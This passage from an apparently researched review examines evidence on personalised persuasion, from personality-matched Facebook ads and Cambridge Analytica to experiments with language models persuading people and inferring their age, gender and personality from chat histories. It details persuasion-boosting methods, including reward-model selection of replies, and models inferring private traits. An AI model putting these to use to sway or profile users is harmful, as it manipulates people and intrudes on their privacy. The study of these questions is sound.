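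| Type of test | Differences significant at the 5% level | Differences above 0.2 standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 3,204 holdout tests | 5% | 0.16% |
| 181,890 comparisons of advertisements or campaigns | 25% | 22% |
| Comparisons with the same settings, aimed at sales or similar actions | 32% | 14.4% |
| 612 comparisons with the same settings, aimed at awareness | 18% | 5.07% |
| 3 comparisons with the strictest settings | About 5% | 0% |

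Chance alone would make about 5% of the differences significant. Judged against that rate, the holdout tests were balanced, but most kinds of comparison were not. Divergent delivery was worst when advertisers chose sales as their goal, because the system then focuses most on finding the people most likely to buy.

Under the strictest settings, every advertisement was a single picture with the same audience, budget and bidding rules, and hardly anyone saw it more than once. Only three recent tests met these conditions. Burtch and colleagues found another 17 in older records and also examined a new test designed this way, and again detected no general imbalance. Researchers can therefore greatly reduce divergent delivery, but they have to design the campaign for that purpose and give up the system's help in finding buyers. *On the persistent mischaracterization of Google and Facebook A/B tests*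 (Boegershausen, Cornil and colleagues, 2025) argues that many researchers have misunderstood what the ordinary tests measure.

A holdout group does not solve the problem either. It gives a valid treatment effect for each advertisement, but the effects still come from different people. Braun and Schwartz illustrate this with two types of user, Poets and Quants, and two advertisements, Words and Numbers. On an arbitrary scale, the effects are:

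| | Effect on Poets | Effect on Quants | Share of Quants among viewers | Average effect in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 12 | 31 | 42% | 20 |
| Numbers | 8 | 29 | 74% | 24 |

Words is the better advertisement for both types of user, but Numbers does better in the test because more of its viewers are Quants, who respond strongly to any advertisement. Divergent delivery can therefore mislead even a company that only wants the best single message for everyone. It also makes the comparison with the better advertisement uncertain in the beauty and crossword campaigns, because the same delivery system produced their counts.

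None of this proves that personality matching failed in 2017. The campaigns measured the combined effect of the advertiser matching messages to segments and Facebook choosing who saw them. An advertiser may not care how much each contributed, but testing whether the matched words were more persuasive requires an experiment that randomly assigns people to messages.

### Cambridge Analytica

Cambridge Analytica, a British political consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 presidential campaign, made psychological profiling famous. It advertised that it had more than 5,000 pieces of data on each of 230 million American adults, and said it could use personality profiles to tailor political messages to voters. The psychologist Alex Kogan supplied some of its data, according to *Weapons of Mass Persuasion* in Behavioral Scientist.

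The US Federal Trade Commission found in 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had obtained Facebook data by deception. Aleksandr Kogan's app, which collected the data, told people that it would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it did. Britain's Information Commissioner reported in 2020 that the company might have exaggerated the size of its database. The company's methods were mostly well known and used widely available technology, and some people inside the company had doubted their accuracy.

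Both investigations looked at how Cambridge Analytica got and used its data, but neither measured whether its messages changed any votes. The Washington Post (2018) gave reasons to doubt that they changed many. Americans probably identify more strongly with a political party than with a beauty routine, so political behaviour should be harder to shift than cosmetics purchases. Cambridge Analytica's clients also faced competition from other campaigns.

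The scandal centred on the misuse of individual records, but Matz and colleagues had targeted their advertisements without using such records. They warned that a company could use the method to collect personality data. If it shows a link only to people whose likes suggest introversion, everyone who follows the link unknowingly reveals that they are probably introverted.

### Political advertisements matched to personality

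Later experiments tested personality matching on political messages without using an advertising platform. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* took ten real advertisements from a pool of 1,552 that had run on Facebook in Britain between December 2019 and December 2021. A language model scored each text by how much it should appeal to people high in openness. Participants then rated how persuasive the advertisements were and answered a questionnaire that measured their own openness. The mismatch between person i and advertisement j was

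mismatchᵢⱼ = |z(opennessᵢ) − z(opennessⱼ)|

where z puts both scores on the same scale. The closer the match, the more persuasive people found the advertisement, first in a group of 440 participants and then in another of 804. This held after allowing for the possibility that some people rate everything highly and some advertisements are better than others.

Carrella and colleagues, whose pop-up warnings failed to remove the advantage of matched advertisements, also matched advertisements to people's openness. They recruited some participants from this earlier research, but for their last study they chose people who had never taken part in such experiments, so familiarity with the experiments can't explain the whole result.

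These experiments avoid divergent delivery because participants saw the advertisements in a survey. Their weakness is that they measured how persuasive the advertisements seemed. An advertisement that seems persuasive may not change the reader's mind, and readers may rate a message highly because they already agree with it. The researchers also compared good matches with poor ones, as Matz and colleagues did, so the advantage of matching over the best single advertisement for everyone could again be much smaller.

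### The best single message and the number of traits

Tappin, Wittenberg and colleagues (2023) included that benchmark in their experiment and measured what people thought about a policy instead of what they thought about an advertisement. MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes the method, which imitates how a well-funded campaign might work:

1. The researchers prepared video advertisements on two policies. One was the US Citizenship Act of 2021, an immigration bill, and the other was universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.
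2. More than 23,000 people took part in an online survey. Each watched one randomly chosen video or, in the control group, received only basic information about the policy.
3. A machine-learning model used the results to predict which video would work best on which people.
4. More than 5,000 participants then took part in a second survey. The researchers assigned them at random to see the video that had done best overall, a video picked by chance, the video the model chose for them, or basic information only.

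When the model chose the video, it used one to four personal characteristics. These included age, gender and party affiliation, according to a summary by the law firm Gilbert + Tobin. MIT News also mentions ideology and moral values.

Videos chosen using one characteristic of the viewer, such as party affiliation, were about 70% more persuasive than the best single video. This is a large relative gain, but the effect itself is usually small. If the best single video moved support for a policy by 3 percentage points, the tailored choice would move it by about 5. The advantage appeared mainly on one of the policies. Gilbert + Tobin's summary gives immigration as its example of a policy on which tailoring helped.

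Using more characteristics brought no further gain. One likely reason is that party already accounts for most of the difference in how Americans react to arguments about such policies. Another is that using more characteristics leaves fewer people in each group. If 500 people watch a video, splitting them by party gives two groups of about 250, but splitting by four yes-or-no characteristics gives 16 groups of about 31, too few to show which video works best on each group. A machine-learning model can reduce this problem by pooling information across groups, but it can't remove it.

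In a second experiment, the campaign used the data to choose which issue to raise with each person as well as what to say about it. The advantage of tailoring was even smaller. The best single message is harder to beat when a campaign can choose any issue, because the campaign can pick one that works well on nearly everybody.

Tappin and colleagues worked under favourable conditions, because they could ask every participant for an opinion right after the video and had thousands of earlier answers to learn from. David Rand, one of the researchers, points out that a company selling goods on Facebook can see who buys and adjust its targeting, whereas a political campaign rarely learns whether it has changed someone's mind. Campaigns can fill this gap with surveys, as in the 146 experiments that Hewitt and colleagues analysed, but a campaign that pays for such a survey also learns which message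 works best overall.

On at least one issue, people differed enough in which message moved them that tailoring was worthwhile. This contradicts the strongest version of the view that political advertisements have uniform effects, which Jacobs-Harukawa takes from earlier research. The useful differences depended on a characteristic that American campaigns can often find in voter records or ask about in a single question, so campaigns would not need a psychological profile to exploit them.

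In research on climate policy described by LSE Impact Blog (2025), "nano-targeting", or tailoring messages to even narrower groups, did not prove uniquely powerful, even though finer tailoring should suit climate policy because different groups prefer different measures. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* likewise found no evidence that AI-written messages customised to the recipient were more persuasive than a single generic one.

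A psychological profile therefore seems to add little once a sender has a good common message and knows one or two basic facts about the recipient. Profiling has succeeded most clearly when matched messages were compared with mismatched ones. In the beauty and crossword campaigns, much or all of the extra sales and installations disappeared when matching was compared with showing everyone the better advertisement. An assistant might infer personality from conversation more accurately than Matz and colleagues could from a single like, and so mistake fewer extraverts for introverts. But to gain much from this accuracy, it would also need arguments that work better on introverts than the best common argument does, and in the crossword campaign the conventional advertisement drew at least as many installations from the people it was not written for as the one designed for them.

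## Language models told about the person they are persuading

The campaigns that matched advertisements to personality chose from only a few finished advertisements. A language model can write a new message for each person, so researchers have tested whether it is more persuasive when it has information about the person. Early results conflicted. *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale* (Matz, Teeny and colleagues, 2024) reports seven small studies, with 1,788 people in total, in which ChatGPT's personalised messages had more influence than its generic ones. For *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) added participants' details to GPT-4's instructions during the experiment. GPT-4's political messages were persuasive, but the targeted ones were no more persuasive than the untargeted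 ones.

The two sides disagreed about what the second result meant. According to Yazan and colleagues' summary, Teeny and Matz argue that tailoring a message to someone's age or gender shouldn't help if that trait matters little to the person, and that personality or moral values would be a better basis. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) agreed that their own experiment had not settled the question. It had used only demographic details, one model and one way of instructing it, and they expected later work to find larger effects.

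### Debates with people and with GPT-4

The most widely quoted evidence for personalisation comes from *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 900 Americans for short online debates on 30 questions, such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each participant debated either another person or GPT-4, arguing for a randomly assigned side. In half of the debates, the opponent received six facts about the participant: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. The researchers instructed GPT-4 to use these facts to choose more convincing arguments.

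Each debate had an opening statement, a rebuttal and a conclusion. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate. The researchers estimated how each kind of opponent changed the odds that a participant ended up closer to the opponent's side. The table compares each kind with a human opponent who had no personal data about the participant.

| Opponent | Change in odds of greater agreement with the opponent | Margin of error |
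|---|---|---|
| Human with personal data | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |
| GPT-4 without personal data | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
| GPT-4 with personal data | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |

An 81.2% increase in the odds of agreement raises the number of people persuaded by less than 81%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If half of the people who debate a human end up agreeing with their opponent, the odds are 1 to 1. An 81.2% increase makes the odds 1.812 to 1, which is a chance of 1.812/2.812, or 64.4%. If only 20% agreed with a human opponent, the same increase would bring the figure to 31%.

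The same calculation produces the study's best-known result, that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than a human in 64.4% of the cases where the two differed in persuasiveness. In a simpler analysis, its average advantage was 0.36 points on the five-point scale.

Both headline figures compare GPT-4 with personal data to a human without it. They therefore combine the effect of replacing the human with GPT-4 and the effect of giving GPT-4 the data. To isolate the second effect, the odds for GPT-4 with data have to be divided by the odds for GPT-4 without data:

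1.812 / 1.219 = 1.487

Personal data raised GPT-4's odds by an estimated 48.7%, but the margin of error runs from −2.9% to +127.6%, which includes no effect. Because of a calculation error, the original article reported this difference as statistically significant, with a p-value of 0.04. The *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, September 2026) gives a p-value of 0.07 and withdraws the claim that GPT-4 with personal data strongly outperformed GPT-4 without it.

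An increase of 48.7% would still be large if real, but the estimate comes from 150 debates with each version of GPT-4. The researchers would have needed about 350 with each to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. Their experiment is good evidence that GPT-4, given a few personal facts about its opponent, can out-argue an ordinary person in a short debate, but weak evidence about how much those facts contributed.

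Other researchers still treat the larger figure as the effect of personalisation. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) cites the 81.2% as evidence that personalisation plays a decisive role. Its experiment personalises every persuasive text and gives neutral texts only to the control group, so it can compare models but can't measure how much personal data add to persuasion.

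The debate format also limits how far the result applies to assistants. In every condition except GPT-4 with personal data, participants tended to move towards the side they had been told to argue for. Defending a position can strengthen people's belief in it, so a persuader in a debate has to overcome resistance that the task creates. People who ask an assistant for advice have usually not just argued against what it recommends.

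### A larger test of the same comparison

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, Science, December 2025) had enough data to measure much smaller effects. Its three experiments had 76,977 participants. British adults talked to one of 19 language models, which argued for a set position on one of 707 political issues. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average. Participants rated their agreement with the position from 0 to 100 before and after, and the researchers compared the final ratings with those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

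The researchers gave the models personal data in three ways:

- **In the instructions.** The model received the participant's initial rating of the issue and their written explanation of it.
- **In training.** The researchers trained models on thousands of earlier conversations that had been persuasive. About half of these came with the participant's rating and explanation, plus nine further facts: age, gender, education, ideology, party, political knowledge, trust in AI, confidence in their opinion and how important they found the issue.
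- **In a reward model.** This is a second model that predicts how persuasive a possible reply will be. The researchers trained it on the same kinds of personal data, and it used them to choose between several draft replies.

Personal data added 0.43 percentage points to the models' effect across all three methods, with a margin of error from 0.22 to 0.64. The effect without personal data was 8.5 points, so the relative gain was about 5%. No method gained more than 1 point from personal data in any experiment.

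This result helps explain why smaller studies disagree. An experiment with about 3,000 responses, analysed in the same way, would have a margin of error of roughly 1 point in either direction and would fail to detect a gain of 0.43 points nearly nine times in ten. Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment detected no effect, but that is compatible with a small benefit. Small studies that do find an effect tend to overestimate it, because only an unusually large estimate would be statistically significant.

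Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that people differ only slightly in which messages persuade them. Their data support this for the kinds of tailoring they tried, but the software assigned each conversation one rhetorical strategy at random, and the personalised reward model could only choose between replies that followed it. The model therefore couldn't choose stories for one person and statistics for another, which is the sort of choice that would matter most if people do differ.

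### Methods that helped more

The same experiments tested other ways of making the models more persuasive. The table shows the persuasive effect without each method and how much the method added, in percentage points.

| Method | Effect without it | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Personal data | 8.5 | 0.43 |
| Instructions to use facts and evidence | 8.34 | 2.29 |
| Reward model, with open-source models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
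| Reward model, with commercial models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of a 200-word text, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |

The most effective instructions told the model to focus on facts and evidence. Models with these instructions moved opinions by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. The gain in the table differs slightly from this 2.26-point difference because the researchers averaged it across experiments differently.

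Two strategies that depend on knowing the listener, moral reframing and deep canvassing, made the models less persuasive than the basic instructions did. Moral reframing presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing draws out the listener's views at length before offering any arguments. Human campaigners have used both, but Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the techniques may work less well when an AI uses them, for example because people think it has less empathy.

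The researchers also measured information density, the number of checkable claims in a conversation. When instructed to use facts, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 such claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 under other instructions. Across strategies, each extra claim was associated with a further 0.30 points of persuasion. The strategies also differed in other ways, so adding one more fact to a conversation would not necessarily have that effect.

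More claims also meant more errors. About 62% of that model's claims were accurate when it was told to use facts, compared with 78% when it wasn't. The errors probably weren't what persuaded people, because when the researchers told another model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. *How do AI models persuade?*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests that accuracy may fall because a model asked for more and more facts eventually runs out of reliable ones.

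Reward modelling resembles how a company learns from past campaigns. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a person's opinion would change, given the conversation so far. At each turn, the persuading model drafted at least 12 replies, and the software sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the effect of Llama 3.1 8B, an open-source model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9, which was at least as high as the effect of the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

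A provider could therefore make its assistant more persuasive using data on what works for people in general, without knowing anything about the user. But for commercial models, the reward model added only 0.63 points, not much more than personal data did. The researchers suggest that these models' drafts were too similar for selecting among them to help much. Changes that developers make for their own reasons can have larger effects. Two versions of GPT-4o, believed to be the same size but trained differently by OpenAI, differed in persuasiveness by 3.50 points, about eight times the gain from personal data.

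Newer experiments found conversation more persuasive than static text, but *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found no clear benefit from interactive messages. The newer result is more convincing because the samples were larger. The effect of talking to GPT-4o also lasted, with 36% to 42% of it remaining a month later. But the researchers paid people to take part, and people using an assistant for everyday tasks may not want to spend nine minutes discussing housing policy.

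### What the model learns without a profile

A conversation gives even an unpersonalised model some information about the user. If someone replies that they support a carbon tax in principle but worry about heating bills, the model can address that worry without having read a profile. Experiments that compare models with and without a profile therefore measure what the profile adds to the things people reveal as they talk, which may be much less than the full value of knowing them.

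In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the personal data probably overlapped heavily with what participants said in the conversation, because it included their own explanations of their views on the issue. Many would have given similar reasons to the model anyway. If so, the models gained more than 0.43 points from adapting to people, though 0.43 may be a fair estimate of what the profile itself contributed.

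This could also explain why Salvi and colleagues estimated a larger gain. Their participants argued for a randomly assigned side, so their statements were an unreliable guide to their own views. GPT-4 also had to keep each of its three contributions to one or two sentences. When a persuader can make only a few points, its choice of points matters more, and six facts about the listener might help it choose. A model that can make 25 claims is likely to include some that suit the listener by chance.

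Learning about the person during the conversation probably explains only part of why personal data produces small gains. If it were the main reason, personal data should help much more when the model writes a single message and gets no reply. Hackenburg and Margetts tested such messages and found no detectable advantage, and *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* found none for its customised messages.

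*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (2025) tested models that argued for leading candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. Yazan and colleagues report that an analysis of the finished conversations identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A further experiment included a group that received no personalised answers, but the difference between the groups was not significant. One possible reason is that people who are open to changing their minds also say more about themselves, which gives the model more to use in personalising its answers. Successful conversations would then look more personal even if personalisation had not caused the success.

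### Messages written for the wrong person

Political experiments mostly give the model accurate data. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg, 2026) also tested inaccurate data. In two studies, 658 and 642 Americans saw six short social media posts, each asking for donations to a different cancer charity. They rated how persuasive each post was and could give some or all of a 10-cent bonus to the charities.

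GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts and people wrote the rest. Generic posts were written for no particular reader. Each personalised post was written for one of 24 groups, defined by age, gender, political leaning and religiosity, so it was tailored to a segment rather than an individual. For false personalisation, participants saw a post written for someone who differed from them on all four traits. For example, a religious, right-leaning man of 60 would see a post written for a young, left-leaning woman who was not religious. Participants did not know which posts were tailored or who had written them.

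The table shows results from the second study. Ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7 and cover only the posts by GPT-4.5. Donations are the average share of the bonus given to each post, averaged across human and AI posts together.

| Type of post | Rated persuasiveness (AI posts) | Share of bonus donated (all posts) |
|---|---|---|
| Generic | 4.94 | 11.1% |
| Personalised | 4.93 | 13.7% |
| Falsely personalised | 4.55 | 11.0% |

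Ratings and donations lead to different conclusions about whether tailoring is worthwhile. In ratings, a charity that used GPT-4.5 would gain nothing from correct tailoring and lose 0.39 points whenever its data were wrong, so it should send everyone the generic post. But correct tailoring raised donations by 2.6 percentage points of the bonus and false tailoring lowered them by only 0.1, so tailoring would raise more money even if most of the charity's profiles were wrong.

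The ratings penalty for false personalisation is the more reliable of these findings, because falsely personalised AI posts scored lower than generic ones in both studies. Correct personalisation did not detectably raise the AI posts' ratings in either study. It increased donations only in the second study. In the first, correctly personalised posts received no more in donations than generic ones, although they received more than falsely personalised ones.

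The second study reused GPT-4.5's posts but had new human writers, who wrote personalised appeals for people like themselves and competed for a bonus. The gain might therefore have come from better tailoring by the human writers rather than from the AI's posts, although the pattern of donations did not differ detectably between the two. The gain could also be due to chance. The amounts were also tiny, since 2.6% of 10 cents is about a quarter of a cent.

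False personalisation did not detectably lower the ratings of posts by human writers. GPT-4.5 may have followed the profiles more closely, so that its posts were more obviously meant for someone else. If so, stronger tailoring would make mistakes more harmful. Real mistakes are usually less extreme than those in this experiment, because a profile that gets somebody's age wrong may still be right about their politics. The drop in ratings for GPT-4.5's posts is therefore closer to a worst case than to the average effect of an inaccurate customer record.

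Even correct information about a person can make an assistant less persuasive. In Yazan and colleagues' flood-barrier experiment, some versions of the assistant drew on participants' work or hobbies in their explanations, and some were made warmer with greetings, praise and emojis. Each change alone reduced the shift in participants' confidence in the experts by about 7 points. An assistant with both changes was about as persuasive as one with neither.

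One explanation is that a personal reference seems out of place in a neutral tone but fits a friendly one. Another is that the analogies diluted the argument, since they made the answers about 21 words longer without adding any reasons to doubt the experts. This would fit the political experiments, where information density was important, but it can't explain why the extra words did no harm in the warm version. The evidence for both penalties is modest, and neither remained significant once the researchers controlled for the length and readability of the answers.

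In every version, between 54% and 60% of participants who had first accepted the experts' recommendation rejected it after talking to the assistant. The assistant was already influential without personalisation, so using these participants' backgrounds added little.

### Comparisons with human writers

Many studies compare how well AI and people persuade, and their results can be mistaken for evidence about personalisation. *LLM-Generated Ads* (Meguellati, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) reports two such studies. In the first, 400 people chose between advertisements written by a language model and by human experts, both tailored to readers high in openness or neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and negative emotions). They preferred the AI's version 51.1% of the time, which is not detectably different from half.

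In the second study, with 800 people, the advertisements used appeals meant for everyone, such as authority, consensus and scarcity. Participants now preferred the AI's version 59.1% of the time. This share was highest for appeals to authority, at 63.0%.

Neither study compared a tailored advertisement with an untailored one, so they can't show which a company should use. The second study used images as well as text, and the researchers attribute part of the AI's advantage to how well the two fitted together. The difference between 51.1% and 59.1% may therefore have little to do with personalisation, which makes it weak evidence that AI is better at general appeals than at tailoring.

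*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) has the same limitation. It combines 12 results from seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations in favour of AI, with a margin of error from −0.05 to 0.09. This is reasonable evidence that AI had no large, consistent advantage over people in the experiments available by May 2025.

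The review can't show whether tailoring works, because only one of its 12 results involved personal data, and that one, from Salvi and colleagues, compared GPT-4 with the data to a human without it. The search also ended too early to include the large political experiments published in Science.

The results behind this average differed widely between studies. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences by the type of model, the subject, and whether the AI had a conversation or wrote a single message. Together these three factors accounted for about 82% of the variation, but the analysis used five separate estimates to represent them and had only 12 results, so it could fit the data well by chance. Another reason to distrust the analysis is that it implied GPT-3 models were more persuasive than their successor, GPT-4, after accounting for the other factors. The finding that conversations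 persuade better than single messages is more credible, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested it directly.

### Why the experiments disagree

Grouping the experiments by what they compared and measured reduces or removes many of the conflicts between their results. The table covers the experiments that report enough detail to be grouped this way.

| Experiment | Personal data | Compared with | Outcome | Result for tailoring |
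|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salvi and colleagues | Six demographic and political facts | Human without data | Attitude | Clear advantage |
| Salvi and colleagues, corrected | The same six facts | Same model without data | Attitude | Possible advantage, not significant |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Opinion and reasons, sometimes with nine more facts | Same model without data | Attitude | 0.43 points better |
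| Hackenburg and Margetts | Demographics | Same model without data | Attitude | No detectable difference |
| Caffier and colleagues, AI posts | Age, gender, politics, religiosity | Generic posts by the same model | Rated persuasiveness | No detectable difference |
| Caffier and colleagues, all posts | The same four facts | Generic posts | Donations | Better in one of two studies |
| Yazan and colleagues | Work, studies or hobbies | Same arguments, no familiar framing | Confidence in experts | Worse in a neutral tone |
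| *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* | Openness | Advertisements that fitted less well | Rated persuasiveness | Better |
| Meguellati and colleagues | Openness or neuroticism | Tailored advertisements by humans | Preference | Cannot show |

The measured advantage of personalisation depends mostly on what researchers compare it with. It looks largest against a human opponent or a message suited to someone else. Against the same model's untailored message, it is usually small or too uncertain to distinguish from zero. The campaigns that matched advertisements to personality showed the same pattern.

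Some studies have no suitable comparison. Yazan and colleagues point out that researchers credited personalisation with part of the success of a well-known experiment on conspiracy beliefs, although the AI had personalised every persuasive conversation. Caffier and colleagues mention another study in which people donated more after a personalised conversation about charity than after a conversation about an unrelated topic. Talking about charity, personalised or not, could have led to the extra donations.

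It also matters which outcome a study measures, because people who find a message persuasive don't always act on it. In the donation studies, the correlation between a post's rating and the money it received was only 0.34 in one study and 0.38 in the other, where 1 is a perfect match. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) describes experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed how much people trusted it but had no consistent effect on their donations. In the flood-barrier experiment, familiar explanations changed participants' confidence without detectably changing their decisions.

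Behaviour is the most useful outcome for companies and charities, but it has the least evidence. Among these experiments, only the donation studies compared tailored and generic messages using real money, and their results conflicted on whether tailoring helped. The political experiments are better suited to measuring small effects, but a change of half a point on an attitude scale is weak evidence of how somebody will vote.

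The type of personal data explains less of the disagreement than Teeny and Matz expected. Messages tailored to demographic facts have mostly produced small or undetectable gains over an untailored message, which fits their argument. But the personality experiments that found clear benefits were smaller or measured how persuasive an advertisement seemed, so they don't show that tailoring to personality would work better in a large experiment measuring attitudes. A fair test would have the same model tailor messages to demographic facts for some people and to a personality profile for others, and compare both kinds of message with its untailored ones.

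The most useful facts may also change with the topic. *Learning to Retrieve User History and Generate User Profiles* (2026) describes a system that searches a person's past posts in an online discussion forum to predict which comments will change their mind. The characteristics that helped the prediction varied between discussions. A fixed list of six or nine facts could easily leave out the one that matters. In a debate about housing, for example, that might be whether someone rents their home.

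A long-term memory would be more likely to contain such a fact, and trials of assistants that build up a memory over several days can test whether it helps. But more data won't necessarily produce a large gain. Hackenburg and colleagues gave their models each person's opinion on the exact issue under discussion and the reasons for it, in that person's own words, and this never added more than 1 percentage point. Few facts in an assistant's memory are likely to be as relevant to a political argument.

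## What chat records reveal compared with marketing databases

Researchers have measured the accuracy of both the profiles that advertisers buy and those that language models infer from chats. Most bought profiles come from data brokers, companies that sell information about people the advertiser has never dealt with. Brokers largely guess from browsing records. For example, a visitor to make-up websites is probably a woman, and a visitor to retirement websites is probably older.

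### The accuracy of bought profiles

Neumann, Tucker and Whitfield checked such guesses in 2016 for *How Effective Is Third-Party Consumer Profiling And Audience Delivery?* (2019). Two of their three tests compared brokers' labels with what members of a survey panel had said about themselves. The table gives the average share of labelled people who fitted the label and the share of people in general who would fit it.

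| Label | Labelled people who fit | People in general who fit |
|---|---|---|
| Male | 42.3% | 50% |
| Male and aged 25–54 | 24.4% | 26.5% |
| Aged 18–24 | 10.7% | 10% |
| Aged 25–34 | 25.7% | 18% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32.0% | 18% |
| Interested in sport | 87.4% | 67% |
| Interested in fitness | 82.1% | 48% |
| Interested in travel | 72.8% | 56% |

The interest labels look the most accurate, partly because they are so broad. Anyone who played, followed or wanted to read about any sport counted as interested in sport. For gender, the brokers did worse on average than a coin toss, with accuracy ranging from 25.7% to 62.7%. This comparison may be slightly unfair, because the 50% benchmark describes the whole population. If the panel had more women than men, even random labels would have been right less than half the time. Shared computers also seem to have caused errors, since accuracy was 51.4%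 in households without children but 37.2% in households with them.

The remaining test covered the whole process of buying advertisements. Six buying platforms had to show a charity's advertisement to Australian men aged 25 to 54, using whatever data and websites they liked. On average, 59% of the views went to these men, more than double the 26.5% expected from random delivery. But the data and the platforms' services cost money, and the cost of reaching the right people can be calculated by combining the hit rates with Neumann and colleagues' typical prices.

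| | Banner, untargeted | Banner, targeted | Video, untargeted | Video, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1,000 views | $1.67 | $4.20 | $11.98 | $18.90 |
| Views by men aged 25–54 | 265 | 590 | 265 | 590 |
| Cost per 1,000 views by these men | $6.30 | $7.12 | $45.21 | $32.03 |

Targeting raised the cost of reaching these men by 13% with a banner ad and cut it by 29% with a video ad. The data cost the same in both cases, but avoiding wasted views saves more when each view is expensive. Broker labels that were right only 24.4% of the time would not have been worth buying at any price.

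### Age, gender and country from chat histories

Earlier research cited in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs* (Zaman and Garimella, 2026) found that language models can infer personal attributes from public Reddit profiles with high accuracy. For their own study, Zaman and Garimella collected the complete, private ChatGPT histories of 1,057 people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan, whose age, gender and country they knew from a survey and the recruitment platform. They removed messages in which people had stated such facts outright, then had Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, infer the facts from the rest.

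The published results for each group imply that the model got the country right for about 81% of users, gender for 76% and age bracket for 52%. Always guessing the most common answer would have been right for 43%, 66% and 40% respectively. Country was probably the easiest because a user's language is a strong clue, as Portuguese is for Brazil. It is also the least useful of the three, since an assistant's provider usually knows it already.

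Neumann and colleagues measured the share of people who fit the labels brokers gave them, and the same measure is available for the chat histories.

| Label | Brokers: correct | People in general | Model reading chats: correct | Users in the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Male | 42% | 50% | 79% | 66% |
| Aged 18–24 | 11% | 10% | 60% | 37% |
| Aged 25–34 | 26% | 18% | 53% | 40% |
| Aged 35–44 | 32% | 18% | 36% | 18% |

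The model's labels were correct much more often than the brokers', but its task was easier because the study had so many young men. Relative to the share of people who fit each label, the model did clearly better than the brokers on gender and the youngest age bracket, slightly better on ages 35 to 44, and slightly worse on ages 25 to 34. The comparison is rough because it covers different people at times ten years apart. It also understates what a provider could do, because a provider would have the messages that Zaman and Garimella removed.

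The model correctly identified 89% of the men but only half of the women, and none of the 59 people aged 45 or over. Its explanations treated technical questions as a sign of a man, fluent English as a sign of an American and an interest in new things as a sign of youth. An advertiser using these inferences to reach women would miss half of them, especially those who ask about software. Broker data have a different bias. Neumann, Tucker and colleagues (2024), in *Data Deserts and Black Boxes*, found that brokers were more likely to have profiles of better-off people, and that these profiles were more likely to be accurate.

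Chats are not always more revealing than older kinds of tracking. A group of 212 Indian participants also donated their Google and YouTube histories and answered more survey questions. The table gives F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1. A model scores high only if it finds most of the people in a category and rarely puts others there by mistake.

| Attribute | ChatGPT | Google searches | YouTube searches |
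|---|---|---|---|
| Age bracket | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Education | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| Voting preference | 0.52 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Gender | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Religion | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.83 |
| Income | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.55 |

The sample was so small that differences of a few hundredths could be due to chance. Still, chats had no general advantage, and even the best source predicted income and voting poorly.

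### Personality

Advertisers have usually bought data on age and gender, but people's main worry about psychological targeting is its use of personality. In *Can LLMs Infer Conversational Agent Users' Personality Traits from Chat History?*, Cögendez, Zimmermann and Zufferey (2026) trained models on 62,090 chats from 668 ChatGPT users, who also took a standard personality test. The models sorted users into three categories for each trait, and in several cases they did better than chance. For extraversion, they did 44% better than the baseline when the chats concerned relationships and personal reflection. If the baseline were one in three, the models would have put 48% of users in the right category.

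*AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds* (Desmarais, 2026) reports a best accuracy of 61% in predicting personality traits. The models predicted agreeableness and emotional stability well but conscientiousness poorly, and they improved with longer histories. An assistant that keeps years of conversations should therefore do better than one that sees a single chat, but these results suggest it could sort users only roughly.

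An assistant can also fill a gap in its information by asking the user a question in the middle of a chat about something else, which a shop's database cannot do. *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024) tested chatbots under several sets of instructions, including one to draw out information about the user's personality. The researchers noted that people might enjoy such a conversation less.

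### What people tell chatbots

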